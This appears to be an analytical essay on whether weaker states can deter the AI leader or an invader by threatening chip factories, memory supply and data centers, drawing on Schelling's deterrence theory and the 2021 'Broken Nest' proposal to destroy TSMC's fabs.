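# Threats against AI chip factories and data centers as deterrent leverage for weaker states

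## Chip factories, data centers and the kinds of threat made against them

Advanced AI systems are trained and then run for users on specialised chips, which supply computing power, or compute. Very few companies can make these chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, using Dutch machines and Korean memory, and American technology companies buy most of the output. The United States is currently the AI leader, meaning the state whose companies or agencies have the most capable AI and the most compute, and China is second.

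Some strategists see an opportunity here for middle powers, states with real economic or military weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. A middle power may still control something that the leading AI state's data centers need. Compute hostages are chips, factories and data centers that one state can destroy or cut off if another misbehaves. A hostage's value depends on its place in the supply chain and on whom the threat is meant to influence.

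### From chip design to data center

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI processors, or accelerators, but its share depends on the measure used. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared concentration across the layers of AI's supply chain and, using analysts' estimates, attributed about 86 percent of accelerators to a single firm. Epoch AI, a research group that counts the world's AI chips, estimates that Nvidia supplies a little over 60 percent of total computing power. Much of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Market figures probably undercount these chips. The lower figure is more useful for assessing leverage because it measures computing power, which is what a leader would lose.

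Nvidia doesn't have its own fab (a factory that makes computer chips), so it sends its accelerator designs to one, usually TSMC's. The fab prints the circuit layer by layer onto a wafer, a disc of silicon. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines. Making these machines is therefore a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers can't easily replace. Wafer supply is less concentrated, but five firms still hold 90 percent of the market. According to Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Japanese and European firms specialise in the equipment and materials that fabs use, while American firms dominate design software.

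Taiwan's share of the most advanced fabrication is usually given as 92 percent, but the share depends on when it was measured and which chips are counted. Akimitsu's figure goes back to a 2021 study, from before TSMC's Arizona factories were producing anything. Liu's comes from the US International Trade Commission and covers only processors below 10 nanometers. (Nanometer labels name generations of chipmaking, and smaller means newer.) TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, counted 16/14 nanometers and everything newer and put the share at 68 percent for 2023, as Semiconductor Digest reported. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites a TrendForce figure of 80 percent for capacity that uses EUV machines, which is closer to what AI needs.

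In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5 percent of global contract chipmaking revenue, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These figures cover both old and new kinds of chip, and TSMC's share includes its plants outside Taiwan. TrendForce also reports that customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity at 5/4 and 3 nanometers, the generations that AI processors use, so if one of these production lines were lost, TSMC would have no idle line to replace it.

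The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside it. Two South Korean companies make most of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does about 90 percent of the kind of packaging that accelerators use, so a new fab in Arizona or Japan doesn't by itself end a buyer's dependence on TSMC.

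The finished accelerators go into data centers, mostly in the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

| Stage | Who leads | Share | Date of figure | Source |
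|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (United States) | About 86% of accelerators | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Three firms | 74% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China | 99% of primary production | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Contract chipmaking, all generations | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
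| Fabrication with EUV machines | Taiwan | 80% of capacity | 2023 | van Gerven |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33% of revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | The Korea Herald |
| Advanced packaging for accelerators | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Ownership of AI compute | Five American companies | 71% | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI |

Akimitsu measures the concentration of such markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American competition authorities regard any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. Concentration therefore rises along the supply chain from the data center back to the tools and raw materials.

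An index by firm can understate how much a government controls, though. Based on HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026, the index is about 3,900 by firm. By country it is about 7,200, because Samsung and SK hynix are counted together, which makes sense if the government in Seoul can direct both. The country index changes little when the two companies swap rank from one quarter to the next.

### What is already installed and what is still to come

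The stock of compute is what data centers already have installed, and the flow is the new compute that arrives in a given period. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Speeds on real workloads can differ from these peak rates.

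Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The estimates behind such totals include delivered chips that have not yet been switched on, and they don't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI thinks retirements matter little while deliveries grow this fast.

Almost all the leverage in the table is over the flow of new chips. If ASML stopped shipping machines, installed accelerators would keep running, and so would fabs that already had their machines. A cut-off in packaging or memory would affect data centers sooner, but the leader would still have everything it had already installed. Reducing that installed stock requires reaching the data centers themselves, which are much more scattered than the chokepoints. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites in September 2026,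 which together held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

### Deterrence, compellence and credibility

Deterrence means discouraging an act that someone has not yet committed. Deterrence by punishment uses a threat to retaliate afterwards, for example by bombing an invader's ports. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for example with sea mines and anti-ship missiles that could sink an invasion fleet. Compellence, a word coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, uses a threat to make a state do something or stop what it is already doing. It is generally harder than deterrence because the target has to give way in public, whereas a deterred state can say it never meant to act.

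Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the threatener will carry out the threat. A small piece of arithmetic shows where it enters. Suppose an act is worth V to the target if it succeeds, and the target puts the chance of success at s. The threatened damage is C. The target expects to suffer it with probability p if it acts, and with probability r even if it holds back. It should then hold back when

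s × V < (p − r) × C.

Deterrence by denial lowers the chance that aggression succeeds. Deterrence by punishment depends on how much damage the threat would do and on its credibility, meaning how likely it is to be carried out if the aggression goes ahead. People tend to forget the chance that the damage happens even if the threatened state holds back. A state that expects to lose its chip supply whatever it does has no reason to hold back, so the state making the threat must convince it both that aggression will bring the harm and that restraint will prevent it. If the harm is almost as likely either way, even a threat of enormous damage won't deter.

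The model is crude but good enough to sort the proposals. It assumes that each government acts as a single, calculating decision-maker, and it leaves out how the target might respond.

### Four threats

The most drastic proposal is for a state to destroy its own fabs. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to do this if China invades. The explosives or sabotage would be on home soil, so the state would not have to get past enemy air defences. But the harm falls first on the country that carries out the threat, which tends to lower p. The destruction is also irreversible and leaves the owner with nothing to bargain with.

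Withholding an input is milder and more flexible. A government can refuse export licences for machines, materials or memory, then tighten the restrictions gradually or lift them when the target gives way. China, for example, began requiring licences in 2023 to export the metals gallium and germanium, and a year later it barred sales of both to American buyers. Gallium then became much more expensive outside China, as Akimitsu recounts.

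Akimitsu uses the theory of costs to explain why a sharp rise in an input's price is weaker evidence of leverage than it looks. When an input's price rises by one percent, the cost of the finished product rises by one percent times the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip (an invented figure, for illustration), doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by about a tenth of a percent, too little to change any country's foreign policy. But a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it. An embargo on a cheap input is therefore effective only if it is tight enough to stop production, and stockpiles, smuggling and other suppliers all make that harder.

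A state acting alone can reduce a leader's existing stock of AI chips only by attacking its data centers, whether by missile, sabotage or hacking. Such an attack is an act of force against a stronger state, usually on its own territory, so the attacker risks retaliation. The best-known argument built on such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 thesis that rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. MAIM is mainly about great powers. A middle power would need to acquire the means to attack and be willing to risk retaliation.

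Finally, a state could hold an agreed means of disabling the leader's compute. This might be a shutdown switch under foreign control, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew a permission. It would disable existing chips without an explosion, and the holder could make the shutdown partial or reverse it. But unlike the other threats, this one requires the target's consent beforehand, when a leader confident of its position has the least reason to give it. The leader would then also have to refrain from secretly engineering a way around it.

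### The silicon shield, and three aims that get confused

The silicon shield, the oldest idea in this debate, is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. It involves no threat by Taiwan. The idea comes from Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong and a former editor of the magazine *Electronic Business Asia*. Addison (2000) argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, an opinion piece for the International Herald Tribune, that an attack would cut off a large part of the world's computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off technology companies' market value. American intervention would then be "highly probable", he wrote, and China would have to think hard before attacking.

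Addison described Taiwan as the third-largest producer of information-technology hardware, but it did not yet make nearly all advanced processors. His examples included TSMC, as well as Acer and Quanta, which supplied computer brands such as Dell and IBM. In the Taipei Times (2001) the following May, he ranked Taiwan only fourth in semiconductors but was more confident of American intervention. He called it "certain" and expected the heads of Dell and Cisco to lobby President George W. Bush on Taiwan's behalf.

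In both articles Addison compared Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil, which he considered the real reason the United States and its allies fought in 1991. The comparison weakens half of his case, because although Kuwait's oil may well have brought the rescuers, it did not stop the invasion. He wrote that Saddam Hussein had concluded the West wouldn't interfere. If so, a vital export can give a protector a good reason to intervene and still fail as a deterrent, because the invader may not expect it to.

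Addison combined two aims that need separate tests. The first is to reduce what China would gain by invading and taking Taiwan. The second is to draw in the United States as a protector by making Taiwan's loss intolerable to it. The AI debate has since added a third aim, restraining the AI leader. Middle powers would threaten the compute of the United States or China to keep either from using AI to dominate everyone else.

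These threats have different audiences and different measures of success. Spoiling the prize is aimed at Beijing, and its effect depends on why Beijing wants the island. Wrecking the fabs works as denial if Beijing is invading to get them, but if it is invading for sovereignty, their loss only adds to the damage it suffers from the war, perhaps modestly. Drawing in a protector is aimed at Washington and requires fabs that are intact and hard to replace. A standing plan to burn them could weaken Washington's reason to intervene, since it might arrive to find nothing left to save. Washington could also respond to its dependence by building fabs at home instead of fighting for Taiwan. Liu therefore treats the shield as a shifting mix of leverage and vulnerability, and warns that concentrating fabs in Taiwan also invites attempts to coerce the island or seize control of its factories.

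Under the silicon shield, Taiwan hopes Washington will come to its rescue, but a threat meant to restrain the leader in AI would target Washington itself. The states best placed to restrict America's chip supply are mostly its allies or, like Taiwan, depend on its protection. The demand is also harder to state than "do not invade". Demanding that an American company halt a training run already in progress would be compellence rather than deterrence, and someone would have to decide what counts as halting.

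The same tools give less leverage against China. American-led export controls already restrict Chinese companies' purchases of advanced chips and of the equipment and software for making them, so governments have less left to threaten to withhold.

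## When a threat that also hurts the threatener is believed

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) reserved the word "threat" for acts that the threatener would rather not carry out when the time came. He called it a warning when someone announced what they would want to do anyway. If Taiwan said its troops would fire on Chinese landing craft, that would be a warning, because the troops would have their own reasons to fire during an invasion, and Beijing already believes they would. Saying it would burn its chip factories would be a threat, because doing so would destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry without driving the invaders out.

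A state makes a threat hoping never to carry it out. If the target goes ahead anyway, carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener without undoing what the target has done. The target can foresee this and may therefore ignore the threat from the start, which is known as the commitment problem. The problem gets worse after the threat has failed because, as Schelling observed, both sides then want a way out, and any loophole the target can see in advance weakens the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he worried that Soviet leaders would expect Washington to reconsider and give them what his children called "one more chance".

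A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling thought, for example, that a driver's threat to smash someone's old car with his own new one would work if the other driver believed it. This part of the theory is encouraging for weaker states, but the harm they would suffer makes such threats hard to believe.

Threats of denial are easier to believe than threats of punishment. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to connect deterrence, which has to work before a war, with defence, which matters once the war has begun. Mines and anti-ship missiles serve both purposes, so a government still has good reason to use them after deterrence has failed, whereas a purely punitive act would not help it defend itself.

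### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a threat to burn the fabs achieves. Suppose an invader is sure to win and values the territory at 85, intact fabs at 15, and not invading at zero. It would lose 40 from the war and another 30 from a chip shortage.

| | Attack, fabs survive | Attack, fabs destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | +85 | +85 |
| Intact fabs | +15 | 0 |
| Cost of the war | −40 | −40 |
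| Chip shortage | 0 | −30 |
| Net gain | 60 | 15 |

The invader wants the territory more than it wants the fabs intact, so it attacks even if it is certain that the fabs will be destroyed. Making the threat more credible wouldn't deter it.

Let G be the invader's net gain without the threat. Destroying the fabs would reduce that gain by 45, the 15 the fabs were worth plus the 30 lost to the shortage. If the invader believes the threat with probability p, it expects to gain G − 45p, so the threat deters only if G is below 45p. Since p can't exceed 1, no threat to these fabs can stop an invader whose G is 45 or more. But if mines and missiles raised the cost of the war from 40 to 70, G would fall to 30, and the threat would deter an invader that thought it more than two-thirds likely to be real. A threat to the fabs can therefore deter an invasion when military defences have already made the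 invader's gain small enough.

Even 45 is too high, because fighting might stop the fabs without any decision by Taiwan, by cutting off their power or driving away engineers and foreign suppliers. If the invader already puts the chance of that at one half, it has already counted half of the loss, and guaranteed destruction adds only 22.5.

The defender's choice comes after the troops have landed. Suppose the fabs are worth 50 to it if it stays free and 10 under occupation, when they would still provide jobs and something to bargain with. Destroying them to keep them out of a victorious invader's hands is worth 5, so once the war is lost, the defender does better by sparing them. The invader can work this out too, so it sets p close to zero and the threat no longer deters it.

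A government facing conquest might care far more about denying the enemy the fabs. If the value it places on this rises from 5 to 12, it will burn them when defeat is certain, but not while it has a real chance of winning, because it would be destroying a free country's main industry. If its chance of winning is w, sparing the fabs is worth 50w + 10(1 − w) and burning them is worth 12(1 − w). It prefers to burn them only when w is below about 4 percent, and by then enemy soldiers may be inside the buildings.

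### Ways to make the threat binding

Schelling's general remedy is for the threatener to change its own incentives beforehand, where the target can see it. In the first version of the example, the defender gets 10 by sparing the fabs and 5 by burning them, so it needs a penalty greater than 5 for sparing them. If the penalty were smaller, the defender would still spare the fabs and would suffer the penalty as well.

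An automatic trigger is the purest way to make such a threat believable, because it leaves nobody with a decision to make. Schelling's illustration comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks safely past the London police because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps one hand on the detonator. The automatic trigger that McKinney and Harris suggested for TSMC's fabs in 2021 has the same logic. But the chemist is safe only because the police believe he would press the detonator. A government that installs a trigger has to prove that it works and that no minister can switch it off, without showing the enemy how to disable it. Nikita Khrushchev took an easier route in 1959, when he told the American statesman Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" if American tanks moved on Berlin. Schelling accepted that such performances can impress people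 but didn't want American deterrence to rest on them.

Automatic triggers also need a precise definition of what sets them off, including whether a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island would count. A narrow definition shows the invader how far it can safely go, but a broad one makes a false alarm more likely. A trigger with a 1-in-200 chance of going off by mistake each year has nearly a 1-in-10 chance of doing so over twenty years. If that happened, the owner would lose its fabs in peacetime.

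Delegation leaves the decision to a human, but one more willing to carry out the threat. Schelling recalled proposals to give German troops nuclear weapons, on the theory that they would hesitate less than Americans, and French proposals to put France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. For a fab, the decision might be delegated to a local commander or an allied government. But an enemy can bribe, isolate or kill a commander, and an ally might want the fabs destroyed when their owner would rather trade them for better terms of surrender.

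A leader can also make a threat more believable by pledging publicly to carry it out, since breaking the pledge would be embarrassing. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can at any moment attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers "audience costs", the domestic political damage from retreating in public, and these rise as the confrontation goes on. A leader who lets them rise reveals something about how willing the country is to fight.

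This remedy seems especially weak for fabs. Voters may punish a president who abandons an ally, but probably few would punish one who spared the factories where they work. A successful invasion might also put an end to elections. The historical evidence gives public pledges little support either. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which a state demanded a change from another and threatened military force. Democracies, which many scholars expected to have the highest audience costs, got full compliance in 40.0 percent of their cases, compared with 42.1 percent for other governments.

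Threats seem to work better when the threatener commits resources up front. *Deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (Harris, 2022) distinguishes "hands-tying", which makes a later retreat more damaging, from sinking costs, which means committing resources now, for instance to a military build-up. In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by troop movements or other shows of force succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5 percent for those without. This is only a correlation, since states may mobilise mainly when they are serious. Wiring a fab with explosives would be a comparable show of force. It would prove that the owner could destroy the fab, and would probably frighten off some of its customers and engineers.

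### Risk, small steps and reputation

A threatener can be believed by risking ruin for both sides rather than promising it. Schelling gave the example of a man who wants his companion to row their boat. The companion won't believe him if he says he will drown them both, but will if he starts rocking the boat. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the threatener creates a danger that neither side fully controls and offers to stop if the other complies.

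One of his hypothetical cases, like the AI debate, involves a weaker state threatening a stronger one. A European country with a few nuclear weapons threatens to use them unless the Soviet Union leaves Hungary. Moscow ignores the threat because carrying it out would be suicide for the country. The country then sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, each set to explode at random. This creates a continuing risk of all-out war without the country ever having to decide to start one, and Moscow can end that risk by leaving. Repeated sabotage of an AI leader's data centers might work in a similar way, with retaliation as the shared danger. But the weaker state would have to endure that danger too, and the leader may be better able to wait.

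Schelling also argued that the threatener should choose the smallest risk that still deters, since a larger one only adds to the threatener's expected losses if the threat fails or is triggered by accident. In the example with G at 30, a device with a 70 percent chance of destroying the fabs is enough, because 0.7 × 45 is 31.5, which is more than G. In one version, he assumed that the risk of an accident rises in proportion to the strength of the threat, in which case the weaker device is also safer for its owner.

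Export controls lend themselves to small, repeatable steps. In Schelling's example, a donor who threatens to end all aid over a minor abuse won't be believed, but one who cuts aid a little for each abuse can show early on that it will follow through. Each step is believable because it does the threatener little harm. But small steps also give the target time to stockpile and find other suppliers, and the target can divide its own conduct into steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling noted that the method works only if both the offence and the punishment can be divided. AI development may come in stages that a supplier could answer one by one, whereas a landing on a defended coast mostly doesn't.

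Small cut-offs can earn a state a reputation for carrying out its threats, but it isn't clear how far that reputation extends to larger ones. According to Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, a state whose willingness to fight is very likely to differ from one dispute to the next doesn't acquire a reputation that affects later challengers. Harris cites the political scientist Daryl Press for the view that leaders judge a threat by the interests at stake now. On either view, a government that has refused export licences three times hasn't shown that it would blow up a fab that is its largest employer, and it can't build a record of doing so because it can destroy the fab only once.

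All of these devices also give the target a reason to move first, so the most dangerous period is between announcing a commitment and completing it. According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone has made the threat. If Taiwan announced that it would finish wiring its fabs next year, an invader that wanted them might attack this year, or make the control rooms its first objective. An AI leader could stockpile parts or sanction the supplier before a cut-off took effect.

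### Why the hostage must be safe if the target complies

Every deterrent threat carries an unspoken promise of safety for a target that holds back. The worked example has so far left out r, the chance that the harm comes anyway. An invader that holds back never had the fabs to lose, but it can still suffer the chip shortage, which costs it 30. Holding back is then worth −30r instead of zero, and the threat deters only if

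G < 45p − 30r.

With G at 30 and p at 0.8, the threat works if r is zero, because 45p is 36, which is more than G. If r rises to 0.3, the right-hand side drops to 27, which is less than G, and the invader attacks. Export controls already put r above zero for China. An unreliable automatic trigger raises r for everyone, so the risk of an accident weakens deterrence even if no accident has happened.

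Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe, because nothing prevents a strong state from making further demands once the target gives in. They supported this with a survey experiment on how Americans respond to a hypothetical dispute with China. They also note that Art and Cronin examined 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy in a 2003 book and found no complete success. Middle powers should find it easier to make believable assurances, since they look less able to follow one demand with a larger one.

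A compute hostage reduces that advantage because the threatener still holds it after the target complies, and can use the same licensing office to back the next demand. More than one state also holds such a hostage, so an AI leader that satisfies South Korea over memory still has no promise from the Netherlands over lithography machines. Schelling describes a similar difficulty in his account of promises, where a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly swear not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

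Giving each side something to lose is one way to make a promise believable. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) distinguished between reciprocal acts that protect a relationship and unilateral acts meant to seize an advantage. He noted that both tend to appear alongside irreversible, specialised investments. Such investments are common in the chip trade. A fab is of little use for anything except making chips, and customers design their processors around a particular fab's methods. Each side would lose heavily if supply stopped, so the supplier's promise to keep delivering is easy to believe, but its threat to stop is harder to believe.

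### Weak states making demands of strong ones

In Sechser's data, threats by the side that spent less on its military won full compliance in 28 of 47 cases (59.6 percent), compared with 59 of 163 (36.2 percent) for the side that spent more. These figures look encouraging for middle powers at first. But a critic on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, objected that, taken at face value, they would make military weakness an asset in coercion, contrary to centuries of thinking about power.

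The objection is fair, and Sechser treats these comparisons as first checks rather than a full analysis. Weak states probably make threats only when they expect to win, so the data leave out the threats they didn't make because they expected to fail. Very few of the cases resemble the AI proposals, too. Only 16 of the 242 pairs of states involved a minor power threatening a major one, and all of the threats were military, so simply refusing to sell chips wouldn't count.

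Whether a strong state's threat works may depend more on what it demands than on how strong it is. In Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a coercer chooses how much to demand without knowing how much the target would endure to resist. A militarily stronger coercer is tempted to demand more, which raises the risk of refusal. If the two sides may meet again, even a target that would prefer to give in has a reason to fight, because resisting now makes it look tough and leads to smaller demands later. Sechser's main example is Stalin's demand for Finnish territory and bases in 1939. Finland refused and eventually lost more land than Stalin had first demanded, but the war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

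In *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), the coercer can compensate the target for the reputational damage of giving in by reducing its demand or adding a side payment. This seems to matter even more when the target is a superpower, because if Washington gave way to one small supplier, it would have to expect the others to try. A middle power therefore has the best chance with a modest request that the leader could grant quietly, such as a share of new chips or access to a model. Asking the leader to give up its advantage in AI is about the largest demand a middle power could make.

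### What a compute hostage needs in order to deter

Interviews about Dutch lithography controls have produced three conditions for leverage over chokepoints, but a threat to compute in general has to meet a longer list:

1. The loss must be large enough. Multiplied by the chance that the threat is real, it has to exceed what the target would gain by acting, after the target's other costs.
2. The threat must add to that loss. Damage that a war or an existing embargo would cause anyway doesn't count.
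3. The threatener must still be able to act when the time comes, even if the target tries to seize the fabs, disable the trigger or retaliate first.
4. The threatener must want to act at that point, or have bound itself so firmly that its wishes no longer matter. The target has to be able to see this.
5. The forbidden act must be something both sides can recognise, and early enough for the target to stop.
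6. The hostage must be reasonably safe if the target complies, from accidents as well as from further demands.
7. The loss must last longer than the target needs to replace what it lost, whether from its stocks, from other suppliers or by building its own factories.

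## The 2021 proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invades

In November 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, McKinney and Harris (2021), two scholars at American universities, published the best-known plan for destroying Taiwan's chip factories. *Broken Nest* proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that Beijing would expect conquering the island to leave China worse off. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. The article appeared in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly, and was its most downloaded paper of the year, according to The EurAsian Times' *US Military Journal Suggests Taiwan Should Destroy Its Semiconductor Industry*.

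McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, later named two inspirations for the proposal: Addison's silicon shield and *The Dark Forest*, a Chinese science-fiction novel. In the novel, Earth might hold off an invasion by threatening to reveal both worlds' positions to a hostile universe, which would doom them both. But people facing extinction have little to lose by carrying out such a threat, while Taiwan's people would still have to earn a living after their chip factories were destroyed.

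### Why they gave up on stopping an invasion

For decades the United States deterred China by denial. President Truman put the Seventh Fleet between Taiwan and the mainland in 1950, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in the 1990s. Clinton's show of force worked at the time, but McKinney and Harris argue that it also led China to invest heavily in anti-ship missiles. By 2021 they thought China could probably overrun Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

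That is one unnamed person's account of a goal, and it isn't much evidence of whether China could meet it. Roger Cliff (2022) rejected the premise in *Broken Nest*, an Army War College podcast about the article. He had concluded in a 2015 book that China couldn't conquer Taiwan in the near term, and he thought the United States could keep it that way without an all-out arms race. McKinney sounded more hopeful about denial in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*. He estimated that China would have to land about half a million soldiers against Taiwan's 169,000, based on the three-to-one ratio American planners had wanted against the island's Japanese defenders in 1944. He said a successful invasion would become impossible if Taiwan also turned its million or more former conscripts into a real reserve.

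McKinney and Harris had another, stronger reason to look for penalties that didn't depend on American forces. A war with China would be ruinous for the United States even if it won, so Beijing may doubt that an American president would choose to fight one.

### What the package contained

"Broken Nest" first calls for Taiwan to strengthen its resistance by buying truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, mobile rockets and sea mines, and by preparing its people for civil disobedience and guerrilla war. It expects this defence to fail eventually, so it adds penalties that would still hurt Beijing after a Chinese victory.

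The main threat they proposed was a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" against TSMC. They cite a figure that China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. (Their later monograph gives 16 percent for the same year, probably because it includes foreign-owned plants in China.) If TSMC stopped production, they argued, China's high-technology industries would shut down in the middle of a war, and the shortage would last for years after the fighting ended. They expected China's leaders to fear this because the Chinese Communist Party bases its claim to rule partly on economic growth and calm at home.

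"Broken Nest" acknowledges that Beijing might not believe the threat. To make it credible, the paper proposes an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed, and a public statement by Taiwan's leaders that they would never let an enemy have them. It cites Fearon's work on audience costs to support the statement, and Sweden's wartime threat to wreck its own iron mines as a precedent. It doesn't describe the mechanism or name who would confirm the invasion. This is a serious gap, because if an official has to confirm the invasion first, the decision still rests with someone who might hesitate.

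The United States and its allies would also offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their rapid evacuation, leaving an occupier with neither the machines nor the people to run them. In a *Broken Nest* podcast recorded that December, McKinney said the industry could eventually replace its machines but would need its engineers to do so. Evacuating them would therefore also limit the lasting damage to everyone else. But thousands of engineers and their families couldn't leave during the 14-hour invasion that *Broken Nest* warns of, so they would have to go before the landing, on a warning that might be wrong. Each false alarm would interrupt production and frighten customers.

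Taiwan would also publicise plans to fire missiles at mainland fabs, including SMIC's plant in Shanghai. McKinney and Harris present this as an addition to the scorched-earth plan, but it may be the more believable threat, because a government already under attack would not have to destroy its own factories to carry it out. It would still have to keep enough missiles intact and accept retaliation against its cities.

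The remaining penalties would come from other countries. The United States would prepare a ban on chip exports to China, with support from South Korea and other allies, and might signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. The paper said that none of these punishments "would suffice to deter" China on its own, but expressed hope that the combination might.

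### Making it tolerable for Beijing to wait

In the last part of the package, McKinney and Harris wanted Washington to reassure Beijing by repeating that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that the United States has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. They think Beijing has more to lose by waiting than it once did, as people in Taiwan identify less with the mainland and the party friendlier to it declines.

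In the worked example, suppose mines and missiles have cut the invader's gain from attacking to 30. Losing the fabs reduces that by 45, so an invader certain to lose them would end up 15 worse off if it attacked. It would not attack if waiting lost it nothing. But if it expects to lose 20 by waiting, because the island is moving toward permanent separation, attacking is the better choice even with the fabs destroyed.

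Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who replied to the article in *Parameters* in 2022, didn't think Taiwan was drifting away. According to Cliff, Chan pointed to polls in which the vast majority of Taiwanese preferred to keep the island's ambiguous status. Chan added that Washington was already giving the assurances the article called for, and Cliff agreed. Harris has since put the problem differently, saying in the ChinaTalk interview that Beijing now suspects Washington of moving away from its "one China" policy. The interviewers brought up a list of 27 "firsts" in American dealings with Taiwan, compiled by Harris and McKinney, which includes the phone call Donald Trump took from Taiwan's president before entering office. If Harris is right, repeating old assurances won't do much, but making fewer symbolic gestures might help.

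### Whether the war would do the same damage anyway

Chan's strongest criticism was that losing some chip plants would be minor for China compared with the enormous damage any war over Taiwan would do to its economy. Cliff agreed, pointing out that China sold more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone. Both would probably stop trading with China, and the European Union might impose an embargo too.

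Chan went further in *TSMC*, a Global Taiwan Institute essay subtitled "Taiwan's Silicon Dagger". He argued that only a threat to the Communist Party's survival would deter an invasion, and that Xi Jinping had already shown he would accept large economic losses to tighten the party's control. This seems too strict, since a lesser penalty can still deter a government that is unsure whether to invade. Cliff's doubt is harder to answer. He said that China already trades and invests freely with Taiwan, so formal unification would have almost no material value to it but great symbolic value. Outsiders therefore can't work out how large a loss would deter Beijing.

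McKinney has answered a related argument, that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. He says this misunderstands deterrence, because China's wish for unification is constant while what it stands to gain or lose by acting on it changes and now includes chips. The logic is sound, but Chan objected that chips are too small a part of China's total gains and losses to matter.

McKinney's reply to another critic strengthens Chan's case. At a Milken Institute event in 2023, Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney called this a strange argument, since a Chinese invasion would already have wrecked Taiwan and thrown the world economy into chaos. If so, destroying the factories would add little to the world's losses, including China's, and McKinney can't also claim that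 the threat gives Beijing much more to lose.

China might not bear most of the added harm, although McKinney said in the 2021 podcast that it would. American customers accounted for 60 percent of TSMC's sales at about that time and Chinese customers for 20 percent, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. Sales figures don't show where the chips are finally used, and factories in China put many American companies' chips into finished products. Still, with that share of sales, American companies seem unlikely to suffer less than Chinese ones.

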